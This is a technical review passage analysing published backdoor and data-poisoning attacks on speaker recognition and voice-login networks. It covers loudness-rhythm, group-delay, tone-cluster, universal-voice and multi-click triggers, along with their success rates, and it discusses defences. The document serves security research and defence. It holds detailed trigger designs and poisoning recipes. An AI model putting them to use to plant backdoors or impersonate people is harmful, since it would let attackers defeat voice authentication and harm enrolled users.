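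The x-vector system's frame-level layers cover too short a stretch of audio to capture most of the rhythm. Within that stretch, even the fastest part of a 1 Hz cycle changes the level by about 8 decibels, and ordinary syllables can do the same. The system probably detects the trigger from the spread of levels over the whole recording. Over complete cycles, the standard envelope keeps the average level within half a decibel of the original but adds variation with a standard deviation of 5.6 decibels. If the level of the untouched speech had a standard deviation of 10 decibels, the trigger would raise it to 11.4.

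Cropping makes this less consistent. In a crop with three quarters of a cycle, the added variation is about 3.3 decibels if the missing quarter is the quietest part and about 6 decibels if it is a part where the loudness changes quickly. The average level also moves up or down by more than 2 decibels, depending on where the crop falls. The network would have to learn a looser pattern than from clips that all contain three full cycles.

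Xiong and colleagues used 3-second segments, so their version of ASMA always ran at 1 Hz. Cai and colleagues do not state the length of their recordings, so the two laboratories may have tested different rhythms under the same nominal settings. This could contribute to their conflicting results on RawNet3. However, segments of equal length should make the trigger easier to learn, and Xiong and colleagues found the attack weaker than Cai and colleagues did.

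### Deeper changes and correct labels

Cai and colleagues also varied the depth of the loudness change on LibriSpeech by keeping the minimum volume at 0.3 and raising the maximum. The d-vector network in the table is an older design that averages its frame vectors.

| Volume range | Gap between loudest and quietest (dB) | d-vector (%) | x-vector (%) | RawNet3 (%) | ECAPA-TDNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
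| 0.3 to 1.0 | 10.5 | 85.65 | 83.23 | 88.76 | 85.98 |
| 0.3 to 1.3 | 12.7 | 87.57 | 86.55 | 90.34 | 91.34 |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | 15.1 | 92.10 | 90.89 | 94.51 | 95.10 |
| 0.3 to 2.0 | 16.5 | 95.88 | 94.76 | 96.62 | 95.75 |
| 0.3 to 2.3 | 17.7 | 96.78 | 95.78 | 98.90 | 97.21 |

The attack succeeded more often on every network as the loudness changes became larger. But even the mildest setting has a gap of more than 10 decibels between the loudest and quietest points, so the experiment does not show whether a subtle change would work. Raising the maximum volume also raised the average volume, although a uniform change in volume is unlikely to have helped much.

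The d-vector results help check the explanation above because this network does not pool the standard deviation. ASMA still worked on it about as well as on the x-vector system. An average can still reflect a wider spread of levels if earlier layers respond to unusually quiet or loud frames, because the average then measures how common such frames are.

Unlike Speed Master, ASMA and FSMA also had some success with clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the target's own recordings. The average success rate over the four networks was 76 per cent for ASMA and 77 per cent for FSMA.

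Cai and colleagues say that they poisoned 9 per cent of the samples, but not whether they mean 9 per cent of the whole dataset or of the target speaker's recordings. If they mean the whole dataset, the experiment used no more than about eleven equally represented speakers, because with more speakers one person's recordings would make up less than 9 per cent. If they mean the target's recordings, 9 per cent is only about eleven files for an average speaker in the full VoxCeleb1 collection. A success rate of 77 per cent would be much more remarkable with eleven poisoned files than in a dataset of eleven speakers.

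### An attack that may not change the pitch

FSMA starts from a rate that climbs from 1 to 4 Hz over the first third of the recording, falls back to 1 Hz over the second and climbs again over the last. Cai and colleagues use this rate to generate a sine wave,

$$m(t)=\sin\!\left(2\pi\int_0^t f(\tau)\,d\tau\right),$$

and apply it to the speech. They say that the result simulates variations in pitch. But they also say that the attack works by "simple time-domain multiplication", and multiplying speech by a wave this slow changes its loudness, not its pitch.

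If the modified speech is $m(t)\,y(t)$, it fades to silence whenever $m(t)$ crosses zero. The sine wave averages 2.5 cycles per second and crosses zero twice per cycle, so this would happen about five times a second. A component at 120 Hz would split into two components, one above and one below it, each within 4 Hz. People would hear the pair as a pulsing sound at 120 Hz.

To vary the pitch, the software has to vary a delay. Ellis (2013), in *Music Signal Processing*, compares this to the Doppler shift, in which a siren sounds higher as it approaches and lower as it recedes. If $d(t)$ is the delay, the output is $x(t-d(t))$ and a component at frequency $F$ moves to

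$$F\,\bigl(1-d'(t)\bigr).$$

For example, a delay that swings by 5 milliseconds either way twice a second moves the pitch up and down by about 6 per cent, or one semitone.

In the listening test, people judged about nine in ten FSMA samples natural, which is hard to reconcile with speech that falls silent five times a second. Perhaps the software added the sine wave to a constant volume, which would make the pulsing gentler, or perhaps it did vary the pitch. The published formulas don't show what the software did, and only the code could. Cai and colleagues link to their code, but the address in the paper differs slightly from the one on the conference page. As described in the paper, FSMA is a faster and less regular version of ASMA.

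FSMA was also the more effective of the two in most tests, succeeding between 97.05 and 99.23 per cent of the time over the eight combinations of network and dataset, compared with between 94.76 and 97.98 per cent for ASMA. When Cai and colleagues widened the range of rates from 1 Hz to 5 Hz, FSMA's success on LibriSpeech rose from between 92 and 97 per cent to more than 99.7 per cent on all four networks. If FSMA does change the loudness, a wider range means faster pulsing on average, and more of each pulse fits within the reach of the frame-level layers.

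### The listening test

Cai and colleagues asked 30 volunteers whether five samples from each attack sounded natural. They also ran 500 LibriSpeech recordings through UTMOS and counted the scores above 3.

| Recording | Judged natural (%) | UTMOS scores above 3, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 100 | 483 |
| ASMA | 96.6 | 452 |
| FSMA | 90.6 | 371 |

Thirty people each judged five samples per attack, so these percentages correspond to about 145 "natural" verdicts out of 150 for ASMA and 136 for FSMA. In their discussion, Cai and colleagues slightly overstate how well the attacks performed. They write that listeners perceived over 95 per cent of the samples from the two methods as natural, but only ASMA reached that level, and the combined figure is 93.6 per cent. They also write that clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 per cent, but on LibriSpeech with ECAPA-TDNN it fell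 from 99.39 to 97.55 per cent under ASMA.

The volunteers' judgments are better evidence of how the audio sounds to listeners than software scores, but they depend on only five recordings per attack. A slow swell in volume could pass for someone moving towards and away from the microphone, which would explain why a change of 16.5 decibels sounded natural to nearly everyone. Honest users who move this way might also set off the backdoor by accident, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

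### Delaying some frequencies more than others

GDBACK uses an all-pass filter, which keeps every frequency at its original strength but delays some frequencies more than others. The delay at each frequency is called the group delay. Xiong and colleagues centre their filter on 4 kHz and run the speech through it ten times. With their settings, and a sampling rate of 16 kHz, each stage calculates its output $y$ from its input $x$ as follows:

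$$y[n]=0.81\,x[n]+x[n-2]-0.81\,y[n-2]$$

Two samples are half a cycle of a 4 kHz wave, so the wave has reversed its sign by the time the filter feeds its earlier output back in. The minus sign reverses it again, so the feedback reinforces the wave. The filter therefore keeps ringing at 4 kHz and releases that energy gradually. A much lower frequency hardly changes over two samples, so the feedback opposes it and the output settles almost at once. Both frequencies eventually reach their original strength.

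The number 0.81 is the square of the pole radius $r$, here 0.9, which controls how long the filter rings. By the delay formula in Clemson University's *All-Pass Filters*, the peak delay of one stage at this centre frequency is

$$\frac{1+r}{1-r}+\frac{1-r}{1+r}=19+0.05\approx 19\ \text{samples}.$$

The delays of the stages add up, so ten stages delay the 4 kHz component by about 190 samples, or 12 milliseconds. The delay is 2.7 milliseconds at 3.5 and 4.5 kHz, and 0.15 milliseconds at 1 kHz. The delay exceeds half its peak in a band about 540 Hz wide.

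ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector system discard phase, but they can still learn such a trigger because group delay also moves energy in time. *Phase and Group Delay* (2025) explains that group delay acts on the envelope of a narrow band, meaning the rise and fall of the band's strength. When a syllable starts, the energy near 4 kHz therefore rises about 12 milliseconds after the energy at low frequencies. A new frame usually starts every 10 milliseconds, so the 4 kHz band is roughly one frame behind the rest.

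That displacement is small enough for the frame-level layers to detect, because they combine neighbouring frames from all frequency bands. It also occurs wherever the speech has energy near 4 kHz, so it can affect much of the pooled average and appears in nearly every crop. ASMA's slow rhythm has neither advantage, which may be why it did worse than GDBACK in the comparison of seven attacks. GDBACK's displacement is hard to see in a spectrogram, where it shifts one narrow strip by about one column.

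### Separating phase from strength

Xiong and colleagues tested what activated the backdoor by altering 1,000 recordings of speakers other than the target, without changing the trained ECAPA-TDNN model. When they kept only the filter's effect on phase, the model identified 99.80 per cent of the recordings as the target. The rate was 0.30 per cent when they kept only the filter's effect on magnitude, 0.10 per cent when they undid the delay, and 0.20 per cent for unaltered recordings. These last three rates correspond to three, one and two recordings, so the differences among them are not meaningful.

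They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to the change in phase. They do not explain how they separated phase from magnitude, and the value of the first two tests depends on this. If they analysed each recording as a whole, the all-pass filter would, by design, have left the magnitudes unchanged, so the "phase only" recording would be almost identical to the ordinary triggered one and the "magnitude only" recording almost identical to the clean one. The results would then confirm that the filter works as intended but show little about the network. If they analysed short frames, the delay would have changed the magnitudes too, making the tests more informative.

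Undoing the delay is easier to interpret. It restores the original timing but leaves any permanent trace of the processing, such as rounding errors. If the backdoor had responded to such a trace, the success rate should have stayed high.

### The delay at 4 kHz

Xiong and colleagues also tested the ECAPA-TDNN model trained with the standard filter by changing the filter only during the attack. They varied the centre frequency, the pole radius and the number of stages one at a time. Lowering the centre frequency from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz reduced the success rate from 98.70 to 0.90 per cent. By contrast, some changes to the other two settings seem to have left the attack almost as strong as before.

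The three sets of results are consistent when sorted by how much each filter delays the sound at 4 kHz. The delays in this table come from the filter formula, and Xiong and colleagues measured the success rates.

| Filter used in the attack | Delay at 4 kHz (ms) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre at 3,000 or 5,000 Hz | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Pole radius 0.50 | 2.1 | 0.00 |
| 2 stages | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| Centre at 3,500 Hz | 2.7 | 0.90 |
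| Centre at 4,500 Hz | 2.7 | 1.50 |
| Pole radius 0.70 | 3.7 | 1.90 |
| 4 stages | 4.8 | 16.60 |
| Pole radius 0.80 | 5.7 | 39.20 |
| 6 stages | 7.1 | 67.90 |
| Pole radius 0.85 | 7.8 | 85.30 |
| 8 stages | 9.5 | 94.40 |
| Standard filter | 11.9 | 98.70 |
| 12 stages | 14.3 | 99.80 |
| 14 stages | 16.7 | 99.90 |
| Pole radius 0.95 | 24.4 | 99.70 |
| Pole radius 0.98 | 61.9 | 95.70 |

The success rate never falls as the delay grows to about 17 milliseconds, whichever setting produces the delay. The model seems to have learnt to respond to the late arrival of sound near 4 kHz, and the attack succeeds half the time at a delay of around 6 milliseconds, half the delay used in training. A filter centred on 3,500 Hz still has a peak delay of about 12 milliseconds, but it delays sound at 4 kHz by only 2.7 milliseconds, and the attack fails about as often as it does with a weak filter centred on 4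 kHz.

A larger pole radius concentrates the delay in a narrower band of frequencies without increasing the total across all frequencies, which could plausibly explain the slight drop at a radius of 0.98. At that radius, the band with more than half the peak delay is only about 100 Hz wide, and the sound in it arrives six frames late instead of one. These results come from one network on one dataset, so RawNet3, which takes the waveform as input, might respond to something else.

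Despite this sensitivity, the attack still works when the whole recording is shifted by 80 milliseconds, nearly seven times the filter's peak delay. The shift delays every frequency equally, so 4 kHz still arrives about 12 milliseconds after 1 kHz, and pooling discards the absolute timing. Retuning the filter changes which frequencies arrive late relative to the others, and the frame-level layers can detect that change.

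Eighty milliseconds is also exactly eight frame steps at the usual 10-millisecond spacing, so the frames divide the shifted speech at the same points as before. A 5-millisecond shift would have been a slightly harder test because it would have changed the contents of every frame, though the relative delays would again have stayed the same.

Xiong and colleagues trained a new model for each centre frequency, attacked it with the matching filter, and found high success over a broad range of frequencies, not just at 4 kHz. Small pole radii and short cascades still worked badly, which suggests that a weak delay is hard to learn. The choice of target speaker mattered a little. With ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech, success ranged from 95.57 to 99.70 per cent over five targets, and the headline result for that combination comes from the target with the highest rate.

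### Whether people can hear the delay

Xiong and colleagues report no listening test with people. Besides the quality predictors, they used Whisper, a speech recognition program, to transcribe 1,000 recordings before and after filtering. The share of wrong words rose only from 6.48 to 6.73 per cent, so the words remain intelligible, though the recordings may still sound odd.

Research on loudspeakers gives some reason for doubt. Liski, Mäkivirta and Välimäki (2021), in *Audibility of Group-Delay Equalization*, collected earlier experiments in which people listened to clicks passed through the same type of filter. Near 4 kHz, listeners began to notice the difference at delays of about 1.3 to 2 milliseconds. GDBACK's peak delay is six to nine times as long. Välimäki, Abel and Smith used long chains of all-pass filters as a musical effect, because the different delays spread a sound into something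 like a chirp.

However, clicks are an unusually demanding test because they are so short that any energy arriving late stands out. Liski and colleagues found that audibility depends strongly on the sound, and that a delay of this kind could be inaudible in a synthetic cymbal that took 80 milliseconds to die away. Most vowels last longer than that and have little energy near 4 kHz. The consonants "t" and "k" begin with short bursts that are more like clicks, so a careful listener would be most likely to notice GDBACK there.

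## From a fixed list of speakers to verifying a claimed identity

Voice login is harder to attack than the fixed lists of speakers in most of the experiments so far, because the person the attacker wants to impersonate usually enrols after training. Suppose a bank installs a trained speaker network in January and a customer called Vera enrols in March. The training data had no label for Vera, so nobody could have attached a trigger to her name. Fortier and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, the training speaker whose label the poisoned recordings carry, from the victim, the enrolled person the attacker wants to impersonate.

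### What a trigger can do to an embedding

An embedding is like an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. Arrows for the same person point in similar directions. The cosine score of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Enrolment adds an arrow for Vera, wherever her voice falls among those of the training speakers.

Poisoning trains the network to turn the arrow of every triggered recording towards the target speaker's, say Tom's. If Vera's arrow is close to Tom's, the recording's arrow ends up close to hers too, and the system may accept the recording as Vera's voice. Otherwise, the attacker fails even if the trigger works as planned.

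A rough calculation shows how similar Tom and Vera must be. Let $q$ be the embedding of the triggered recording, $t$ Tom's and $v$ Vera's, all scaled to length 1. The arrow $q$ will miss $t$ slightly, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the direction of the miss usually has little to do with Vera. In that case

$$q\cdot v\approx(q\cdot t)(t\cdot v).$$

Suppose that triggered recordings score 0.9 against Tom and that the system accepts scores above 0.6. If Tom and Vera score 0.8 against each other, the attacker scores about 0.72 against Vera and is accepted, but if Tom and Vera score only 0.6, the attacker scores about 0.54 and is rejected.

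An attack on identification can also succeed with a weaker match to the target speaker. A closed-list model picks the speaker with the highest score, so it labels a recording as Tom's at a score of only 0.4 if everyone else scores lower. A verification system with a threshold of 0.6 would reject that recording even if the attacker claimed to be Tom.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim in advance might want a single trigger that matches everybody, but geometry limits this too. Let $m$ be the average of the enrolled people's embeddings and $\bar\rho$ the average score between two different people. With many people enrolled, the trigger's average score against all of them is

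$$q\cdot m\le\lVert m\rVert\approx\sqrt{\bar\rho}.$$

A trigger can average 0.6 only if the network scores different people at least 0.36 against each other on average. If that average is 0.1, no trigger can average more than about 0.32. Poisoning can raise this limit only by raising the scores between different people, which makes it harder for the system to tell them apart.

### One trigger for each group of speakers

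In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) tested adding the same quiet tone to recordings of every training speaker. They argue that the network will either fail to learn the trigger or place different people so close together that the network stops being useful.

Their own attack uses several triggers:

1. A clean, ready-made network computes an average embedding for each training speaker.
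2. A standard grouping algorithm, k-means, sorts the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices.
3. The attacker gives each cluster a tone at its own frequency, 45 decibels below the loudest speech, and poisons 15 per cent of the data.

Each tone appears under the names of all the speakers in its cluster, so the network should learn to place it among them. A person who enrols later will probably be near one of the clusters. The attacker doesn't know which one, so they try all 20 tones in turn.

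Zhai and colleagues used TIMIT, which has clean recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and a subset of VoxCeleb with 500 speakers and 20 recordings per speaker. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table gives the attack success rate first and the equal error rate second, both in per cent.

| Network and dataset | No poisoning | One tone for everyone | 20 tones, one per cluster |
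|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 2.5 / 4.3 | 0.0 / 7.7 | 63.5 / 5.3 |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 4.0 / 12.0 | 99.5 / 21.1 | 52.0 / 13.0 |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 0.0 / 3.1 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 47.3 / 4.0 |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 0.8 / 11.3 | 2.5 / 19.7 | 45.0 / 15.7 |

The single tone succeeded in only one of the four cases, where it pushed the equal error rate above 21 per cent. On x-vector with VoxCeleb, it raised the rate nearly as much and still failed. The cluster attack worked about half the time and usually raised the rate less. Zhai and colleagues describe its equal error rates as on par with those of clean models, but this is generous for x-vector on VoxCeleb, where the rate rose by 4.4 percentage points.

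These success rates count an attack as successful if any of the 20 tones is accepted. If each vulnerable person matched exactly one tone, an attacker limited to three attempts would succeed only 3/20 as often, or about 10 per cent of the time on TIMIT with the d-vector network. Adding clusters generally increased the success rate with little effect on the equal error rate, but it also increases the number of attempts. Playing all 20 tones takes two minutes, since each lasts six seconds according to *MASTERKEY*.

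### A universal identity

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, replaced the tones with the attacker's own voice. A Siamese network uses two copies of the same network, with identical weights, to process the two recordings being compared, one in each copy. During training, they presented pairs of recordings, one from the attacker and one from somebody else, as if both came from the same person, so that the network would accept the attacker as anyone who enrols.

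They tried two ways of doing this, both based on GE2E, the training objective that Zhai and colleagues also used. GE2E moves each recording's embedding towards its own speaker's average embedding and away from other speakers' averages.

The "Inner" method replaces some of several other speakers' recordings with the attacker's. GE2E then pulls the attacker's voice towards each of these speakers while pushing the speakers apart. The "Outer" method starts from a normally trained network and adds a separate objective term that rewards only closeness between the attacker's recordings and every speaker's average.

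| Recordings that the attacker uses | Inner: TIMIT / VoxCeleb1 (%) | Outer: TIMIT / VoxCeleb1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the attacker's recordings | 36.1 / 22.1 | 91.0 / 74.8 |
| A fixed set | 17.1 / 15.5 | 92.0 / 87.4 |
| Copies of one recording | 10.2 / 16.2 | 87.8 / 83.1 |

Under the Outer method, the equal error rate was at most 4.8 per cent on TIMIT and 14.4 per cent on VoxCeleb1, compared with 4.3 and 12.0 per cent for clean models. But the Outer method adds a term to the training objective, which only someone who runs the training can do. The Inner method leaves the objective unchanged, so its much lower success rates better indicate what an attacker could achieve with poisoned data alone.

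Zhao and colleagues also allowed several attempts. They tested with the same ten recordings they had used in training and counted a success if at least one was accepted. In the bottom row of the table, however, 87.8 and 83.1 per cent are in effect success rates for a single attempt, because if all the attempts use copies of one recording, they should all get the same result.

That is far more practical than playing 20 tones. It is unclear how much better the attack itself is, because Zhao and colleagues took their figures for the cluster attack from the earlier paper, which used about half as many VoxCeleb speakers and assumed an attacker who did not control the training. They also tested only the d-vector network. Its equal error rate was 12 per cent before any attack, which suggests that it did not separate the VoxCeleb voices very clearly. That would make it easier for one voice to resemble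 many people.

### MASTERKEY and the average voice

*MASTERKEY* also aims for one trigger that works on everybody, but without controlling the victim's training. The attacker designs the trigger beforehand on a substitute network. If $c_j$ is the average embedding of training speaker $j$, the best trigger embedding is the one with the smallest average distance to all of them:

$$e^*=\arg\min_e\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert e-c_j\rVert.$$

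This is roughly the average voice. A generative model produces about three seconds of speech in that voice, with words such as "my voice is my password". The attacker adds this speech to every training speaker's recordings until it makes up 15 per cent of each person's audio. An average voice should need less distortion of the embedding space than a tone, because it already has something in common with most people's voices.

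The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained networks on poisoned data. They then enrolled 310 people from TIMIT and LibriSpeech whose recordings they had left out of training. The attacker needs only one attempt per victim. The table compares the original networks with versions fine-tuned on two objectives, one that compares embeddings and one that classifies speakers.

| Network | Success: original / comparison / classification (%) | Equal error rate: original / comparison / classification (%) |
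|---|---|---|
| d-vector | 0 / 100 / 100 | 4.75 / 5.67 / 10.6 |
| VGG-M | 52.2 / 87.5 / 100 | 9.37 / 8.46 / 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68 / 78.3 / 75.5 | 6.37 / 8.7 / 9.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 0 / 72.4 / 74.1 | 7.83 / 6.8 / 9.1 |
| AERT | 0 / 77.8 / 72.1 | 11.3 / 7.5 / 16.6 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 64.1 / 79.6 / 70.7 | 5.56 / 9.63 / 12.4 |

The unpoisoned ECAPA-TDNN already accepted the average voice as a match for 64.1 per cent of the enrolled people. Poisoning raised this share by 15.5 or 6.6 percentage points, while the equal error rate rose by nearly three quarters or more than doubled. Most of the attack's success on this network therefore came from the average voice itself, not from a backdoor.

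The backdoor effect is much clearer in the d-vector network, where the attack's success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent. But the rate fell back to zero when the attacker poisoned less than 9 per cent of the audio, or fewer than 75 per cent of the speakers. Three other networks were less sensitive to the amount of poisoned audio, and attacks on them succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time even when only 1 per cent of the audio was poisoned.

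All these rates depend on the acceptance threshold. *MASTERKEY* counts any cosine score above 0.75 as a success for every network. A real system would set its threshold from the scores its own network gives genuine users and impostors, and poisoning can change those scores.

In one of the study's experiments, the researchers poisoned subsets of TIMIT and attacked 921 people from LibriSpeech. The trigger worked on 245 of them with 200 poisoned speakers, 862 with 300, and all 921 with 400 or 500. In the largest run, the trigger's average score against the enrolled people was 0.92.

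By the inequality above, different people must then have scored at least 0.85 against each other on average. Since no score can exceed 1, more than a third of the pairs of different people must have scored above the 0.75 threshold, which would make the system nearly useless even without an attack. With a stricter threshold, the system might tell people apart, but it might also reject the trigger more often. *MASTERKEY* gives no equal error rate for this run, so the attack's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against a working login system.

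The comparison with the cluster attack is also doubtful. *MASTERKEY* reports reproducing this attack with success rates of 63.5 per cent on TIMIT and 52.0 per cent on LibriSpeech. Zhai and colleagues had already published the same two rates, with the same equal error rates, for TIMIT and VoxCeleb, so the figures probably don't come from an independent test.

The researchers also played the trigger through a loudspeaker up to a metre from the recording phone, and over a telephone call. In most of the loudspeaker tests, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. For the telephone, the paper gives a success rate of 80 per cent in one place and an average of more than 60 per cent in another. These tests used the same fixed threshold.

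### More targets on a larger dataset

An attacker who cannot build a universal trigger could instead plant many triggers, each with its own target, and hope that one target resembles the victim. Fortier and colleagues measured how well a single model can learn several triggers at once. They trained on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, many more than the three earlier attacks used.

Each target had its own click and its own group of speakers, with 20 per cent of the group's segments poisoned. Each group had 250 speakers, except in the run with 50 targets, where each had 100. The table gives identification results for clicks of constant loudness.

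| Targets | Training segments poisoned (%) | Poisoned segments per target | Average success (%) | Range across targets (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1,062 | 97.49 | – | 92.14 |
| 5 | 4.04 | about 1,010 | 83.72 | 79.34–90.34 | 92.08 |
| 10 | 8.15 | about 1,010 | 72.29 | 53.75–93.82 | 91.96 |
| 20 | 16.63 | about 1,040 | 75.40 | 53.16–93.32 | 91.56 |
| 50 | 16.63 | about 410 | 65.98 | 50.33–93.20 | 91.05 |

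The fall in average success from one target to 20 can't be due to a shortage of poisoned data, since each target had about 1,000 poisoned segments in every run. Weaker clicks probably explain part of the fall, but even the best click in each larger run did worse than the only click in the single-target run. If that click kept the same target and speakers in the five-target run, as the numbering suggests, adding four other clicks lowered its success rate by at least 7 percentage points.

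The further drop at 50 targets has two possible causes. The network had to learn more clicks, and it had less than half as many poisoned segments for each. An attacker with a fixed amount of poisoned data would face both problems, but the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

When a click failed, the model rarely named the target of a different click. This happened at most 0.35 per cent of the time, even with 50 clicks of equal length. The clicks were therefore distinct enough for the network, and in most failures the model must have named someone who was not a target.

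The earlier run, in which all 20 targets shared one click, had the opposite problem. Its success rate averaged 5.08 per cent, almost exactly the 5 per cent that an equal split among the targets would give, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0.89 to 14.87 per cent.

Fortier and colleagues note that a shared trigger could still be useful where a system accepts any of several people, such as a door that opens for a whole team. It is much less useful for voice login, where the caller has to match one particular person.

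### Finding a training speaker who resembles the victim

Fortier and colleagues then tested verification, with 1,211 people from VoxCeleb1 as enrolled users. They calibrated the scores on trials without triggers and used the equal error rate threshold, so they measured their success rates at a realistic setting.

The researchers began with the model that already contained 20 clicks and 20 targets. For each target, they chose the most similar enrolled person as the victim. Because the targets had been fixed in advance, the similarity scores ranged from only 0.33 to 0.73, and most of the attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

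For a best case, the researchers compared every enrolled person with every training speaker, more than seven million pairs, and kept the 20 closest, whose similarity scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. They then trained a new model with the training speaker in each pair as a target. Where similarity exceeded 0.80, several of the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Others failed despite high similarity, possibly because the click was weak. The researchers also measured similarity by averaging each person's recordings, which hides how much a voice varies from one recording to the next.

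The pairs at the top of that range are somewhat suspicious, because a score of 0.98 would be remarkable for two different people. One explanation is that the same person appears in both datasets under different labels. If so, the victim was in the training data, and the attack was much closer to ordinary identification. Fortier and colleagues do not report checking for this.

Such close pairs are rare. For most of the 1,211 enrolled people, the closest of the 5,994 training speakers scored only between 0.50 and 0.70, and the attack succeeded much less often at those scores. The best case also requires the attacker to have recordings of the victims before poisoning the data, and then to find a target who sounds like them. An attacker who just hopes that a suitable person will enrol can expect to do no better than the earlier experiment, where the researchers chose the best available victim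 for each target.

The backdoor would be hard to notice in normal use. The equal error rate on the standard VoxCeleb1 trials rose from 2.38 per cent to 2.61 per cent in the experiment with preset targets, and to 2.55 per cent in the best case. It rose by less than 0.3 percentage points on two other sets of trials, one of them deliberately hard.

### Why the cluster attack may fail at scale

Fortier and colleagues report that the cluster attack "did not yield successful results when applied to large-scale datasets such as VoxCeleb2". They publish no figures for this attempt, so it is unclear how many clusters they tried or how close the attack came to working.

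One possible explanation is the size of the clusters. With 20 clusters, Zhai and colleagues had about 28 speakers per cluster on TIMIT and 23 on VoxCeleb. The same number of clusters on VoxCeleb2 would put about 300 speakers in each, and a tone placed among 300 speakers may not be close enough to any of them. To keep the clusters as small as Zhai's, the attacker would need more than 200 tones. At six seconds each, trying them all would take over 20 minutes. Fortier's results also suggest that a network would have trouble learning so many triggers.

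The quality of the network probably matters as well. *MASTERKEY* argues that large datasets help the attacker because a new person is more likely to resemble somebody in them. In its test, the average similarity between a new person and the closest training speaker rose from about 0.5 with 100 speakers to above 0.7 with 900. Fortier and colleagues had more than six times as many speakers, yet most of their closest matches scored below 0.7. The two studies used different networks and recordings, but one likely reason is that Fortier and colleagues' network, which had an equal error rate of 2.38 per cent, keeps different voices further apart. Adding training speakers gives a new person more possible matches, but it also helps the network separate voices.

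Zhai and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. *STEP* (2026) reran their public code to test a defence, but it used a d-vector network and TIMIT, where the attack was already known to work. Only one brief report therefore documents the failure on VoxCeleb2, although that failure is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

### Federated training and pretrained encoders

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines their updates. A dishonest participant can try to plant a backdoor through its updates. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Towards Federated Automatic Speaker Verification* (2024) describes such an attack, designed to work despite differences between the participants' data and to evade checks for anomalous updates. The paper claims better performance than earlier attacks.

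The attack in *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses no trigger sound. The attacker picks a few of the network's internal units and looks for a value they rarely produce, perhaps for one recording in a thousand. The attacker then relabels the training recordings that produce this value as a chosen speaker, so the model learns to name that speaker whenever the value occurs.

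The reported success rate is 100 per cent on TIMIT, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb2, but this counts only the cases in which the units produced the chosen value, and the attacker can't control when that happens. The tests covered identification, including a version that can reject people not on the list, so they do not show that the attack would work on a system that checks one claimed identity.

Pretrained encoders are another possible route. These are large general-purpose speech networks that developers download and adapt to their own tasks. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies backdoors in four of them, WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, on tasks that include transcribing speech and recognising a speaker's emotion, age or gender. A backdoor that changes a speaker's apparent gender needs to move a recording from one broad category to another, whereas impersonation requires the recording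 to closely match one particular person's voice.

### Timing and speed triggers

None of these verification studies uses a change of speed or tempo, a rhythmic change of loudness or a frequency-dependent delay as the trigger. The success rates that Ye and colleagues report for speed changes are for identification. Xiong and colleagues also restrict their delay attack to a closed list of speakers, and the only attacks they cite as attacks on verification are the cluster attack and the universal identity. Fortier comes closest to testing timing by placing clicks at random positions, but does not break down the verification results by position.

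In the features that Ye and colleagues plotted, slowed recordings of different people formed a single group. If they also do so in the embedding that a verification system uses, most of them should score well against the target. But the victim would still have to resemble the target, and slowing the speech doesn't make that more likely. A useful experiment would repeat Fortier's comparison with a speed trigger instead of clicks, using the same pairs of targets and victims.

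## Defences and how they fare against each kind of trigger

A defender can inspect the training data, examine or retrain the finished model, or screen each recording before the model identifies the speaker. Each defence relies on an assumption about the trigger, for example that it is a separate sound or that only a few parts of the network respond to it. Many of these assumptions are false for triggers that alter the whole recording.

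Most published tests of defences come from the researchers who designed the attacks. They mainly tried general-purpose defences from 2017 to 2019, often with only one set of settings. Cai and colleagues list six newer defences they left for future work. Defences made for audio are recent. *SpeechGuard* (2026), which aims to detect triggers while a speech recognition system is in use, notes a gap in defences designed for speech. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) deals directly with voice login.

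### Checking the training data

A defender could find recordings with changed labels by using an independent speaker verification model to compare each recording with a trusted sample of the person named on its label. The defender does not need to know the trigger, only to assume that the altered voice still differs from the target's. Added sounds, loudness changes and small delays should preserve that difference. A speed change makes a voice less like the original speaker's, but there is no reason why this should usually make it more like the target's.

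Suppose an attacker has poisoned 60 of 10,000 recordings, the rate Ye and colleagues used for their speed trigger, and the verification model misclassifies 1 per cent of poisoned recordings and 1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag about 59 poisoned recordings and 99 clean ones, so a person would have to listen to fewer than 160 files. Even a check that found only half of the poisoned recordings could help, because removing them would cut the poisoning rate to 0.3 per cent, below the 0.4 per cent at which the speed trigger began to work well.

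The trusted samples are essential. In the single-target attack by Fortier and colleagues, the target's label probably had about fifty poisoned segments for every genuine one, so a check against the average voice under that label would compare each segment mostly with other people's voices. The verification model must also come from a different source, since a model trained on the same poisoned data might accept the triggered recordings as the target.

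Cai and colleagues acknowledge that users might detect their attacks by noticing that a recording's voice doesn't match its label, but did not measure how often this happens. Clean-label poisoning avoids this mismatch, but it made both of their attacks less successful and worked poorly for Speed Master. The cluster attack on speaker verification should avoid it too, because it adds quiet tones to recordings without changing their speaker labels.

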